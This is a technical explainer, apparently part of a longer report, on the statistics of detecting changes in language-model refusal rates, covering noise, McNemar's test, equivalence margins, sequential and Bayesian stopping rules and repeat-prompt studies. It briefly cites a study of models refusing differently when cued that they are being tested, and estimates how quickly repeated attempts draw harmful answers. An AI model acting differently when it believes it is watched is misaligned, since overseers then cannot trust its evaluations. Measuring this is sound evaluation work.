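Lowering the temperature can reduce within-prompt noise, but it also changes the quantity being measured and can increase between-prompt noise, which repeats don't reduce. In Miller's example, a single token decides the answer, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 they all round to 0 or 1. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single response at the original temperature. Wang found a similar shift in real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where within-prompt noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and between-prompt noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

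Rounding distorts changes in refusal probability even more than it distorts the probabilities themselves. If a single token decides whether the model refuses, a fall in a prompt's refusal probability from 98% to 55% doesn't show up at temperature 0, because the model refuses every time in both versions, while a fall from 51% to 49% shows up as a change from always refusing to never refusing.

When one token settles the outcome and the software reports token probabilities, Miller suggests the better shortcut of recording the probability itself. A single query then gives the refusal probability with no sampling noise. This rarely works for refusals in current models, which may reason at length before responding or refuse halfway through an answer.

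### More prompts or more repeats

For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are at least as good as repeats. If N/K prompts are each sent K times to each version, the estimated average change has a variance of (K × D + W₁ + W₂)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. In the example, about 1,775 prompts sent once each would give the same 80% power as 200 prompts sent 14 times each, with 1,775 responses per version instead of 2,800. Repeats are worthwhile when good test prompts are hard to write and responses are easy to collect, or when the evaluator wants to measure the change on a particular list of prompts.

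Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to find the opposite. They simulated comparisons of two models against human raters, using distributions fitted to real ratings of toxic and offensive text, and found that five to ten responses per item were often too few. For a fixed total number of responses, using as many as 100 per item could give a more sensitive test than using more items. This result was for measures such as mean absolute error, which uses the size of the difference between the model's average rating and the raters' average on each item, regardless of its direction. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the raters than the other, more items worked better than more responses per item.

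Random rises and falls in refusals tend to cancel across prompts when an evaluator averages the signed changes, but not when they average the absolute changes. If a model has a refusal probability of 0.5 on every prompt, the average absolute change per prompt will be about 50 percentage points with one response per prompt from each version, 18 points with ten and 6 points with a hundred, even if the update changes nothing. An evaluator who wants to know how much individual prompts moved in either direction therefore needs many repeats.

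Some prompts add almost nothing to a comparison because their scores are unlikely to change. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged its accuracy, and they recommend dropping such questions. They had Llama-3.1 8B answer 12,032 questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.3, and its score on 5,604 of them never changed. Dropping those would have cut the test nearly in half while keeping 86% of the changed scores in a comparison with one compressed version of the model and 89% with another.

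For refusals, testing only borderline prompts can greatly reduce the number of responses needed, but it can also miss changes in other prompts. Testing only the 20 prompts in the middle group, five times each, would have detected their 20-point fall with more than 80% power, using 100 responses per version instead of 2,800. But the evaluator would have needed to know which prompts to pick, and would have learned nothing about the other 180. If the update had instead lowered the refusal probability of the 160 reliable prompts from 0.98 to 0.90, the model would have answered them five times as often, and the shorter test would have missed it. The evaluator should also collect fresh responses from the old version after choosing the prompts, because some prompts look borderline in a pilot only by chance. Their measured refusal rates will move back toward the true rates in the next test whether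 or not the model has changed.

The two versions can have different numbers of repeats. A developer who tests many updates against one baseline can sample the baseline heavily and store the results. With 50 stored repeats of the old version in the 200-prompt example, each new version needs only eight repeats for 80% power. However, any chance error in the baseline carries over into every comparison, and the stored responses are a fair baseline only if the serving system and the judge have not changed since.

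### One response per prompt

If each version is given each prompt once, the results can be sorted into four counts: prompts that both versions refused, prompts that both answered, prompts that went from refusal to answer, and prompts that went from answer to refusal. McNemar's test uses only the last two. If the refusal rate has not changed, a prompt whose verdict changed is equally likely to have gone either way, so the test calculates how likely fair coin tosses would be to produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Programs can compute this probability exactly, but often use an approximation when many verdicts have changed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written text, switches to the approximation at 25 changed verdicts.

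In the 200-prompt example, the evaluator should expect about 11 prompts to change from refusal to answer and 7 from answer to refusal. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 occurs in 48% of sets of 18 coin tosses, so this result is far from significant. Significance would require a split of at least 14 to 4. An unchanged model would also produce about 18 changed verdicts on these prompts, split evenly on average, so only the direction of the changes, not their number, can be evidence of an update here.

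Kübler and colleagues found the same in real models. Rerunning Llama-3.1 8B at temperature 0, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores on about 25,000 questions. Two versions that store numbers at lower precision changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores. Gains and losses almost cancelled in the first, but the second lost 0.79 points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They use a one-sided test because they only want to catch losses. Changes in refusals usually matter in both directions, so a two-sided test is needed.

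The minimum detectable change also depends on d, the share of changed verdicts, and is about 2.8 × √(d/n) for n prompts. In the example d is 9%, so a test of 200 prompts sent once each can reliably detect only changes of about six points or more, three times the change that occurred. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to methods for answering questions about videos. For methods of choosing frames, the minimum detectable change was 8.3 to 10.4 points with 200 questions and 4.1 to 4.5 points with 900. The published gains it examines were only one to five points.

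*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses McNemar's test on refusals. It sent models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English and five Indian languages, with cues suggesting that the model was being tested or that it was in real use, and compared the refusal labels prompt by prompt. Testing each model and language separately meant 24 tests on the harmful prompts and 24 on the benign ones. At the 5% level, 24 tests would produce about one false alarm if the cues had no effect. The study therefore applies the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of the 24 p-values to be below 5%/24, or about 0.2%, the next below 5%/23, and so on until one fails.

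Testing only the overall average can also miss a change confined to one topic. Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed model's overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, which was not significant (p = 0.21), while a test of its largest fall on any single benchmark gave p = 0.014. That test simulates how large the biggest of several falls would be by chance, so it already accounts for picking the worst one. An evaluator who runs several such tests and accepts whichever is significant still raises the false alarm rate.

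### Claiming that nothing changed

Developers often want to show that an update did not change how often a model refuses, but a non-significant difference is not enough to show this. The evaluator must choose in advance a margin m, the largest change that would not matter, and then show that the true change is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of m or more and the other to rule out a rise of m or more. Both are ruled out at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m.

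For the prompt that went from 18 refusals in 20 to 15 in 20, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 34 percentage points to a rise of 4. Its equivalence bound, the largest change still compatible with the data, is therefore 34 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed about as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives tables of how many questions such a claim needs, but they are too optimistic. If nothing has changed, the estimate can still stray too far in either direction, so 80% power requires it to stay within 1.28 standard errors of zero on both sides. Singh uses 0.84, which gives about 60% power. The corrected formula for one response per prompt is

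n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m²

If verdicts change on 12% of questions, the median in Singh's data, and the margin is two points, the correction raises the number of questions needed from the 1,855 in Singh's table to about 2,570. Singh also says that detecting a difference takes more questions than ruling out one of the same size. With the correction, ruling it out takes more, because the standard error has to be smaller: 2/2.93 (0.68) points to rule out a two-point change, compared with 2/2.80 (0.71) to detect one.

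Repeats also help an evaluator show that any change was small. If an update truly changed nothing in the 200-prompt example, ten repeats of each prompt would give the evaluator an 80% chance of establishing that the average moved by less than two points. With only one response per prompt, the evaluator would need about 1,950 prompts for the same chance.

A change can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models performed equally well in both languages, within a margin of ten points. McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models, but all 12 passed the equivalence test. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but for harmful prompts that a model refuses 99% of the time, it would let the share of answers rise from 1% to almost 11%.

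Two versions with equivalent average refusal rates can also differ on individual prompts. Among the 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models that Singh collected from public records, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy for both models, but in 128 of those the models differed on which questions they got right. Similarly, if an update makes a model answer ten harmful prompts it used to refuse and refuse ten others it used to answer, the refusal rate is unchanged. To find those prompts, the evaluator has to test each prompt separately, with enough repeats for a single-prompt comparison, and correct for running 200 tests. Without the correction, the tests could raise up to ten false alarms at the 5% level.

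## The theory of tests that may stop early

The sample sizes so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of responses in advance and tests once, at the end. In practice responses come in gradually, and a large change can be obvious early on. If an update makes a model refuse half of the harmless prompts it used to answer, a few dozen prompts will show it, and another thousand would waste money. But if the evaluator stops as soon as an ordinary significance test gives a significant result, the false positive rate will be much higher than 5%.

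### Why peeking fails

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 prompts to two copies of the same model, tests for a difference after every 40 prompts, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. This is peeking, and each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. The looks share much of their data, so the five risks overlap and do not add up to 25%, but they still come to 14%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for two-sided tests at the 5% level:

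| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Spacing the looks unevenly can raise the false alarm rate further. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, course material from a summer institute in statistics at the University of Washington, gives the example of two looks, one after 10 observations and one after 10,000. The two results are almost independent, so the false alarm rate is close to 9.75%, compared with 8.3% for two evenly spaced looks.

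The last row of the table holds even though more data brings the observed difference closer to zero, because the standard error shrinks as well. The test compares the ratio of the difference to its standard error with 1.96, and that ratio keeps rising and falling. Given unlimited time, it will pass any fixed threshold.

An ordinary confidence interval keeps its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can therefore make the stated coverage wrong, even though the evaluator isn't waiting for a particular answer. For example, the Wald interval has zero width as long as the model has refused every time, so an evaluator waiting for a narrow interval could stop after the first response.

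### Looking at planned times

A group sequential design allows a fixed number of looks at the data and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, the difference has to exceed 2.413 standard errors instead of 1.96, equivalent to a p-value below 1.58%. The O'Brien–Fleming design is much stricter at first and relaxes later, with a threshold of 4.562/√i at look i.

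| Look | Share of the data | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | O'Brien–Fleming p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 2.281 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 2.040 | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule is simpler than it looks. It demands the same total surplus at every look. In the earlier 200-prompt example, about 9% of verdicts change between versions when each prompt gets one response. The evaluator would stop once the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by about nine, whether that happens after 40 prompts or 200. (With so few changed verdicts the bell curve is a rough guide. SISCER recommends computing a p-value suited to small samples and comparing that with the p-value boundary.)

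The choice of boundary can decide whether a result is significant. Pocock describes a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the organisers had planned five looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other, a difference of 2.06 standard errors (p ≈ 4%). That would have been significant in a trial with a single look. With five looks, it narrowly passes the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 2.040 but falls short of Pocock's 2.413. An evaluator who picks the boundary after seeing the data therefore raises the risk of a false positive, as peeking does.

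Both designs originally required equally spaced looks. Alpha spending removes this restriction. The evaluator chooses a function that says how much of the 5% risk may have been used up by the time a given share t of the data has arrived. A common choice, which behaves like O'Brien–Fleming, is

risk spent by t = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. SISCER works through a trial planned to end at 200 deaths, with looks after 58 and 110, and the arithmetic is the same for 200 prompts. After 58 prompts t is 0.29, and the function allows a risk of 0.006%, which gives a threshold of 4.00 standard errors. By 110 prompts the total allowance has risen to 0.50%. Software then finds the second threshold, 2.81, at which the chance of a false alarm at either look is exactly that. The last threshold, at 200 prompts, is 1.97. The evaluator need not fix the number or timing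 of the looks in advance, but must not choose them because of what the results look like so far.

Strictly, t is the share of the information collected so far, where information is the inverse of the variance. This differs from the share of runs completed when the evaluator adds repeats instead of prompts. In the 200-prompt example, going from five repeats per prompt to ten lowers the variance of a single prompt's observed change from 0.0208 to 0.0122, so the halfway look has 59% of the information, not 50%.

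Planned looks slightly raise the largest sample a study might need but reduce the sample it uses on average. In SISCER's example, with four looks and 90% power, the maximum rises from 165 patients per group to 168 with O'Brien–Fleming spending and 195 with Pocock spending. With two looks, 80% power and a true change of the size planned for, a study uses on average about 90% of the fixed sample under O'Brien–Fleming and 85% under Pocock. The reduction is much greater when the true change is larger than planned. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a Brazilian stroke trial that planned for 690 patients and stopped at its first look, after 174.

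An evaluator may also stop because a significant result has become unlikely. Ciolino and colleagues note that stopping for futility does not raise the false alarm rate, though it lowers the power.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply Pocock's method to benchmarks for models that process images and text. They list its assumptions as independent observations, a test statistic that roughly follows a bell curve, and a number of looks fixed in advance. For refusals, the bell-curve assumption is the weakest of the three, because a model that refuses 99% of the time may not have answered any prompts by the first look.

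### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that compares two specific hypotheses and lets the evaluator check the result after every response. Suppose a model's over-refusal rate is 5%, and the evaluator wants to know whether an update has raised it to 10%. After each response to a new harmless prompt, the evaluator computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the responses so far if the rate is 10%, divided by their probability if it is 5%. A refusal is twice as likely at 10%, so it doubles the ratio. An answer has a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.947. Each refusal therefore adds 0.693 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, and each answer subtracts 0.054.

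The test stops in favour of 10% when the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, and in favour of 5% when it falls to a lower boundary B. To find A, consider every sequence of responses that ends at the upper boundary. Each is at least A times as likely at 10% as at 5%, so the total probability of ending there is also at least A times as high. At 10% that probability is the power, 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing the change. At 5% it is the false alarm rate, α. So 1 − β is at least A × α. The same argument at the lower boundary shows that β is at most B × (1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities, ignoring the small amount by which the last response overshoots the boundary:

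A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, A is 16 and B is 0.21, and their natural logarithms are 2.77 and −1.56. At the start of the test, four refusals in a row are enough to conclude that the rate is 10%, and 29 answers in a row are enough to conclude that it is 5%. After 100 responses, the test stops if there have been 11 or more refusals, or 5 or fewer, and otherwise continues.

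The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average step. If the rate is 5%, the total ends at 2.77 in 5% of tests and at −1.56 in the rest, an average of −1.34. Each attempt moves the total by −0.0167 on average, so the test takes about 80 attempts. If the rate is 10%, it takes about 92. Overshoot makes the true averages somewhat higher. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about 149 attempts for the same error rates. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) cites a proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample at both hypotheses.

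That result doesn't cover other refusal rates. At a true rate of about 7.2%, refusals and answers balance, so the total doesn't tend to move either way. Tests then average about 115 attempts, and more than a quarter run past 149. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because the test will report 10% a little over a third of the time and 5% otherwise, and both are wrong. With stricter error rates, even the average length can exceed the fixed sample size. In an example in *Fading Boundaries* (2020), Wald's test needs on average only a third of the fixed sample when either hypothesis is true, but about four observations more than the fixed sample when the true value is midway between them.

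Wald's test has no maximum length, but if responses are independent, the total must eventually cross one boundary. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the problem when it says the procedure is bound to continue forever if the truth lies between the hypotheses. An evaluator with a limited budget can instead use a test designed to minimise the worst-case average length. For hypothesised refusal rates of 30% and 50%, with both error rates at 5%, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) gives a worst-case average of 45.2 observations for such a test and 50.8 for Wald's.

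In a before-and-after comparison, a more serious problem is that the evaluator has only an estimate of the old rate. Ten refusals in 200 harmless prompts give an estimate of 5%, with a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The test's nominal 5% false alarm rate applies only if that estimate is exactly right. If the true rate was 8% all along and the update changed nothing, the test of 5% against 10% would still indicate an increase about half the time.

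Testing the two versions against each other avoids this. R-bloggers' *Wald’s graphical sequential inspection procedure* explains Wald's own procedure for comparing two processes. The inspector tries both processes in pairs and, as in McNemar's test, counts only the pairs with different outcomes, so the old rate no longer matters.

### Betting against no change

An e-process requires neither a planned maximum sample size nor a single alternative hypothesis. It can be thought of as the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis of no change. Each bet must be fair, meaning that if nothing has changed, it does not increase the bettor's wealth on average. If the bettor's wealth grows large, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

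Wald's likelihood ratio is such a process. If the over-refusal rate is 5%, the next response has a 5% chance of doubling the ratio and a 95% chance of multiplying it by 0.947. The average multiplier is therefore 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is exactly 1 if 0.947 is left unrounded.

By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 1/α. Fair bets cannot raise the average, whatever rule the bettor uses for quitting, so at any time t the average wealth is still at most 1. Let P be the probability that the bettor has reached 1/α by then. Those cases contribute at least P × (1/α) to the average, and wealth is never negative in the others. So P/α ≤ 1, and P ≤ α. Since this holds for every t, it holds however long the test runs. An evaluator who rejects "no change" when wealth reaches 20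 will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of tests, even when checking the result after every response and stopping at any time.

Average wealth must be at most 1 under every possible stopping rule. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, defines an e-process this way. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) require only that average wealth be at most 1 at each fixed time, which isn't enough. Suppose someone buys a new lottery ticket every day, worth 20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth 1 on average on any fixed day, but a buyer who stops at the first winner will almost certainly end up with a ticket worth 20. The test that Richter and colleagues built does satisfy the stronger condition, because they fix each bet before seeing the responses it applies to.

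Now suppose an evaluator sends the same prompts, in random order, to the old and new versions of a model, once each. Prompts with matching verdicts don't affect the bet. Before each changed verdict, the bettor stakes half of the current wealth on "less refusal", meaning that the old version refused and the new one answered. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the bet is fair if the average refusal rate hasn't changed. After 16 changes towards less refusal and 4 towards more, wealth is

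1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 41

which is above 20, so the evaluator can report a fall. Eight wins in a row would have been enough. McNemar's test on the same 20 changed verdicts gives a two-sided p-value of 1.2%, but only if the evaluator had planned to stop there.

The false alarm guarantee holds for any stake, but power depends heavily on the stake's size. With a stake of half the current wealth, wealth grows in the long run only if more than 63% of changed verdicts go the predicted way. In the 200-prompt example about 61% do, so wealth would slowly shrink even though refusals really had fallen. Wealth grows fastest when the bettor stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it, where q is the true share of changes in the predicted direction. In the example that fraction is 22%, and wealth would then take about 1,350 prompts on average to reach 20.

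The evaluator doesn't know q, but can spread the initial wealth across many stakes and add up the results. With the 16-to-4 split, spreading it evenly over every possible stake in both directions gives a wealth of 10.3, which is too little to reject. Spreading it over "less refusal" alone gives 20.5, which is barely enough. Richter and colleagues instead train a small neural network on the earlier responses to choose the next bet, and they divide each gain by a factor that allows for a tolerated amount of change. They tested this on toxicity and translation, not on refusals.

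### Intervals that remain valid

To get a confidence sequence, the evaluator runs a separate e-process against every possible refusal rate and keeps the rates for which the e-process's wealth has stayed below 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever excluding the true rate is at most α. The evaluator can therefore watch the interval and stop when it is narrow enough, excludes zero change, or lies inside an equivalence margin.

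This flexibility makes the intervals wider. For the prompt that a model refused 18 times out of 20, the wealth against a candidate rate v can be the average likelihood of those responses over all possible rates, divided by their likelihood at v. The rates with wealth below 20 run from 59.0% to 99.6%, whereas the Wilson interval, which assumes that the sample size of 20 was fixed in advance, runs from 69.9% to 97.2%.

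Testing for longer may not help if the claim extends beyond the prompts in the test pool. *CELEUS* uses part of α for a confidence sequence for the average over a fixed pool of N prompts, and the rest, α₂, for the possible gap between that pool and the population it came from. For a rate between 0 and 1, the allowance for this gap is ±√(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)). With α₂ at 2.5%, it is 10.5 percentage points for a pool of 200 prompts and 1.5 for a pool of 10,000, even after the evaluator has tested the entire pool. No stopping rule can make up for having too few prompts, although this bound is conservative.

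### Why repeats are not fresh prompts

Early stopping makes it more tempting, and more dangerous, to treat repeats of a prompt as new evidence. Suppose a model always refuses 5% of harmless prompts and always answers the rest. If the evaluator draws one of the refused prompts first and runs it four times, the four refusals push Wald's ratio to 16, and the test accepts an over-refusal rate of 10%, even though the true rate is 5% and the evaluator has tested only one prompt.

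Paired bets have the same weakness. An update might make the model refuse half the prompts less often and the other half more often, leaving the average refusal rate unchanged. Repeating the first prompt would then give the bettor a long run of changes in one direction. This would be good evidence that the refusal probability for that prompt had changed, but concluding that the average had changed would be a false alarm.

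The remedy is to place one bet per prompt. The evaluator draws prompts at random, sends each one K times to both versions, and calculates d, the old version's share of refusals minus the new version's. The evaluator then multiplies wealth by 1 + λd, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1. If the average refusal rate hasn't changed, d averages zero for a random prompt and the bet is fair, however similar the responses to repeats of a single prompt are. With K = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is the bet described above. More repeats make d less noisy, so the evaluator can stake more. For a population like the 200-prompt example, with ten repeats and a stake close to 1, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 210 prompts on average.

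Hsu and Shekhar observe that question order also matters, because when a list starts with many easy questions, the early results represent the whole list poorly. If a refusal test starts with all the medical prompts and stops early, its result may apply only to medical prompts. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users of deployed systems adapt to earlier responses and conversations carry context forward, so successive results depend on each other. E-processes can tolerate some dependence, because they require only that each bet be fair given everything seen so far. Wald's boundaries and the usual group sequential thresholds make stronger assumptions. Alarms that run for months in deployed systems need further methods.

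### Choosing between them

| | Fix in advance | Sample compared with a fixed-size test | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential design | Maximum sample, and either the looks or a spending rule | Slightly larger maximum; smaller average if a change exists | Bell-curve approximation; timing of looks does not depend on results |
| Wald's test | Two refusal rates and both error rates | Roughly 30% to 45% smaller on average at either rate; no maximum | Independent responses; exact baseline |
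| E-process | A rule for betting, which may use past data | Similar average with a good stake, larger with a poor one; no maximum | Each bet is fair given the past |

In the same example of 5% against 10%, an e-process that uses the likelihood ratio with a threshold of 20 and no lower boundary takes about 145 attempts on average to detect a true rate of 10%, compared with 92 for Wald's test. Wald's test is quicker partly because it can stop at its lower boundary, which makes it miss a fifth of real changes. The e-process never has to stop before it detects a change, but an evaluator who runs out of money can stop at any point and report that the evidence was insufficient. A later evaluator can then continue the same e-process from where it stopped.

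For most updates, the evaluator has a fixed list of prompts and a known budget, so alpha spending works well and has little downside. An e-process is better when the length of testing is unknown. Wald's test suits a narrow job, such as checking a model against a contractual limit, where the two rates come from the contract rather than an estimate. The choice also depends on the consequences of each error. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop asking a model the same reasoning question, and accepts a very high β because missing a dominant answer does little harm. Missing a rise in harmful answers is more serious, so a safety evaluator needs a lower β.

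### Estimates after an early stop

All of these methods control false alarms, but none makes the observed difference an unbiased estimate. A study stops early when its results so far are extreme, and they are extreme partly by chance. More data would reduce the effect of chance, but a study that stops early doesn't collect them.

Suppose an update lowers a refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and the evaluator plans to look at the results halfway through, when the standard error is about 5 points. Pocock's threshold for two looks is 2.178 standard errors, so the study can stop halfway only if the observed fall is at least 11 points, which is more than the true fall. About 42% of such studies stop there, and they report an average fall of 14.7 points. Across all studies, including those that continue, the average is about 11. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries stop only 21% of studies halfway, but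 the average fall reported by those studies is 17 points. Wald's test can overestimate by even more, since it can stop after four refusals in four attempts, which give an estimated over-refusal rate of 100%.

A confidence sequence remains valid when the test stops, so it is better to report than the raw difference with an ordinary interval. An evaluator can also collect a new sample of fixed size after the test has stopped and estimate the change from that sample alone. Clinical researchers usually lack this option because patient data cost more to collect than model responses.

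### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesians think this whole discussion rests on a mistake. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model refuses a prompt more than 70% of the time, and sees 18 refusals and 2 answers, the second answer coming last. The same responses give a one-sided p-value of 3.5% if the evaluator planned to make 20 attempts, but 1.0% if the plan was to stop at the second answer. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(19, 3) under both plans. This is because a stopping rule that depends only on responses already seen multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every possible refusal probability, and that factor cancels when the posterior is normalized.

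Frequentists reply that an evaluator who checks every update needs to know how often an unchanged model will set off the alarm, and stopping on a posterior does not guarantee any limit on that rate. Suppose the evaluator puts a uniform prior on the share of changed verdicts that go towards less refusal, and stops when the posterior gives at least 97.5% probability to a shift in one direction. Five changes in the same direction give 98.4%. An unchanged model has a 6.25% chance of producing such a streak in its first five changed verdicts, already above 5%, and with unlimited data it will eventually pass the threshold. Lee and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that stops questioning a model once a posterior looks decisive.

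A Bayesian can reply that the prior was at fault, because a uniform prior gives zero probability to an update that changes nothing, which is a common case. The evaluator can instead give that case a probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly. The evidence for a change is then measured by the Bayes factor, which is the average likelihood of the data under a change divided by their likelihood under no change. For 16 changes against 4, the Bayes factor is 10.3, which equals the wealth spread over every stake, and the posterior probability of no change is still 9%.

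The match is exact because a Bayes factor against a single fully specified hypothesis is an e-process. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* describes the corresponding guarantee for likelihood ratios. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who reports a change only once the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If the prior odds were even, the posterior probability of no change at that point is also below 5%. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) likewise gives a condition under which a Bayesian rule keeps its false alarm rate at or below α no matter when the data are checked. Bayesians and frequentists still disagree about rules that lack such a guarantee. For those rules, the Bayesian conclusion is only as reliable as the prior, and a developer would need a record of many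 past updates to know how often refusals really change.

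## Experiments that repeat the same prompts

In the 200-prompt example, the model refused four fifths of the prompts almost every time and switched between refusing and complying on only a tenth. The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends on how much real models' responses vary between repeats. A few researchers have measured this, mostly in small models, by sending the same prompts to an unchanged model many times.

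### How often the label changes

Larsen tested four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), which is small by current standards. Each model responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts that received more than one label, from the October 2026 revision of the paper:

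| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These flip rates depend on the number of repeats, because a single odd response makes a prompt count as flipped. If a model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, the prompt has a 10% chance of flipping in five attempts, 33% in 20 and 87% in 100. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable. The last column is higher than the others partly because it uses more repeats and partly because it mixes temperatures.

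The share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label is less affected by this problem. It averaged 94% to 97%, depending on the model. For 7% to 12% of prompts, it was below 80%, Larsen's threshold for calling a prompt unstable.

Many of the flips involve partial answers. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped when partial answers had their own label. This fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4%, less than half the original rate, when they counted as refusals.

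The yes-or-no results also help estimate how the variance of refusals splits within and between prompts, which the theory left open. When partial answers count as compliance, an average of 3.2% of the responses to a prompt have that prompt's less common label. The within-prompt variance is therefore at most about 0.033 out of a total of about 0.14. This is at most a quarter of the total, compared with a third in the 200-prompt example and a half in Wang's rule of thumb. If an evaluator sends 100 such prompts once to each of two identical models, the paired difference has a standard error of at most 2.6 percentage points. Treating the two sets of responses as coming from separate samples of prompts would give a standard error of 5.3 points.

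The variation is concentrated in a few kinds of request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright requests also received full compliance 45.9% of the time. One explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a song lyric, for example, is harmful.

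The exact figures need some caution because the unstable prompts in these categories add up to about 132, but no single model had more than about 125 in total. Either some prompts fell into two categories or the analysis pooled several models, in which case part of the instability is disagreement between models. Either way, a list without copyright requests would probably produce far fewer flips.

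Larsen also estimated how quickly a persistent user would get a harmful answer. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once in 20 attempts. For these, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. But this median leaves out most of the prompts with rare compliance. A prompt that the model answers 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of being among the 454, and if it is, its estimated compliance rate will be at least 5%. The other 3,050 combinations aren't necessarily safe either, since 20 attempts without compliance only put the 95% upper bound on the compliance probability at 14%.

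### Are three repeats enough?

Larsen recommends at least three repeats per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for decisions about deployment. The advice comes from a test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model labeled 20 responses to each prompt, and Larsen took the most common label as the "ground truth". Larsen then drew smaller samples from the same 20 responses and counted how often their most common label matched it.

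With this judge, 68% of prompts got the same label all 20 times, so any sample matches on those. Subtracting them gives the agreement on the prompts that varied:

| Repeats | Agreement, all prompts | Agreement, prompts whose label varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 77% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 85% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 88% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Three repeats thus gave a different label from the full 20 on about 15% of the prompts where repeating could make any difference.

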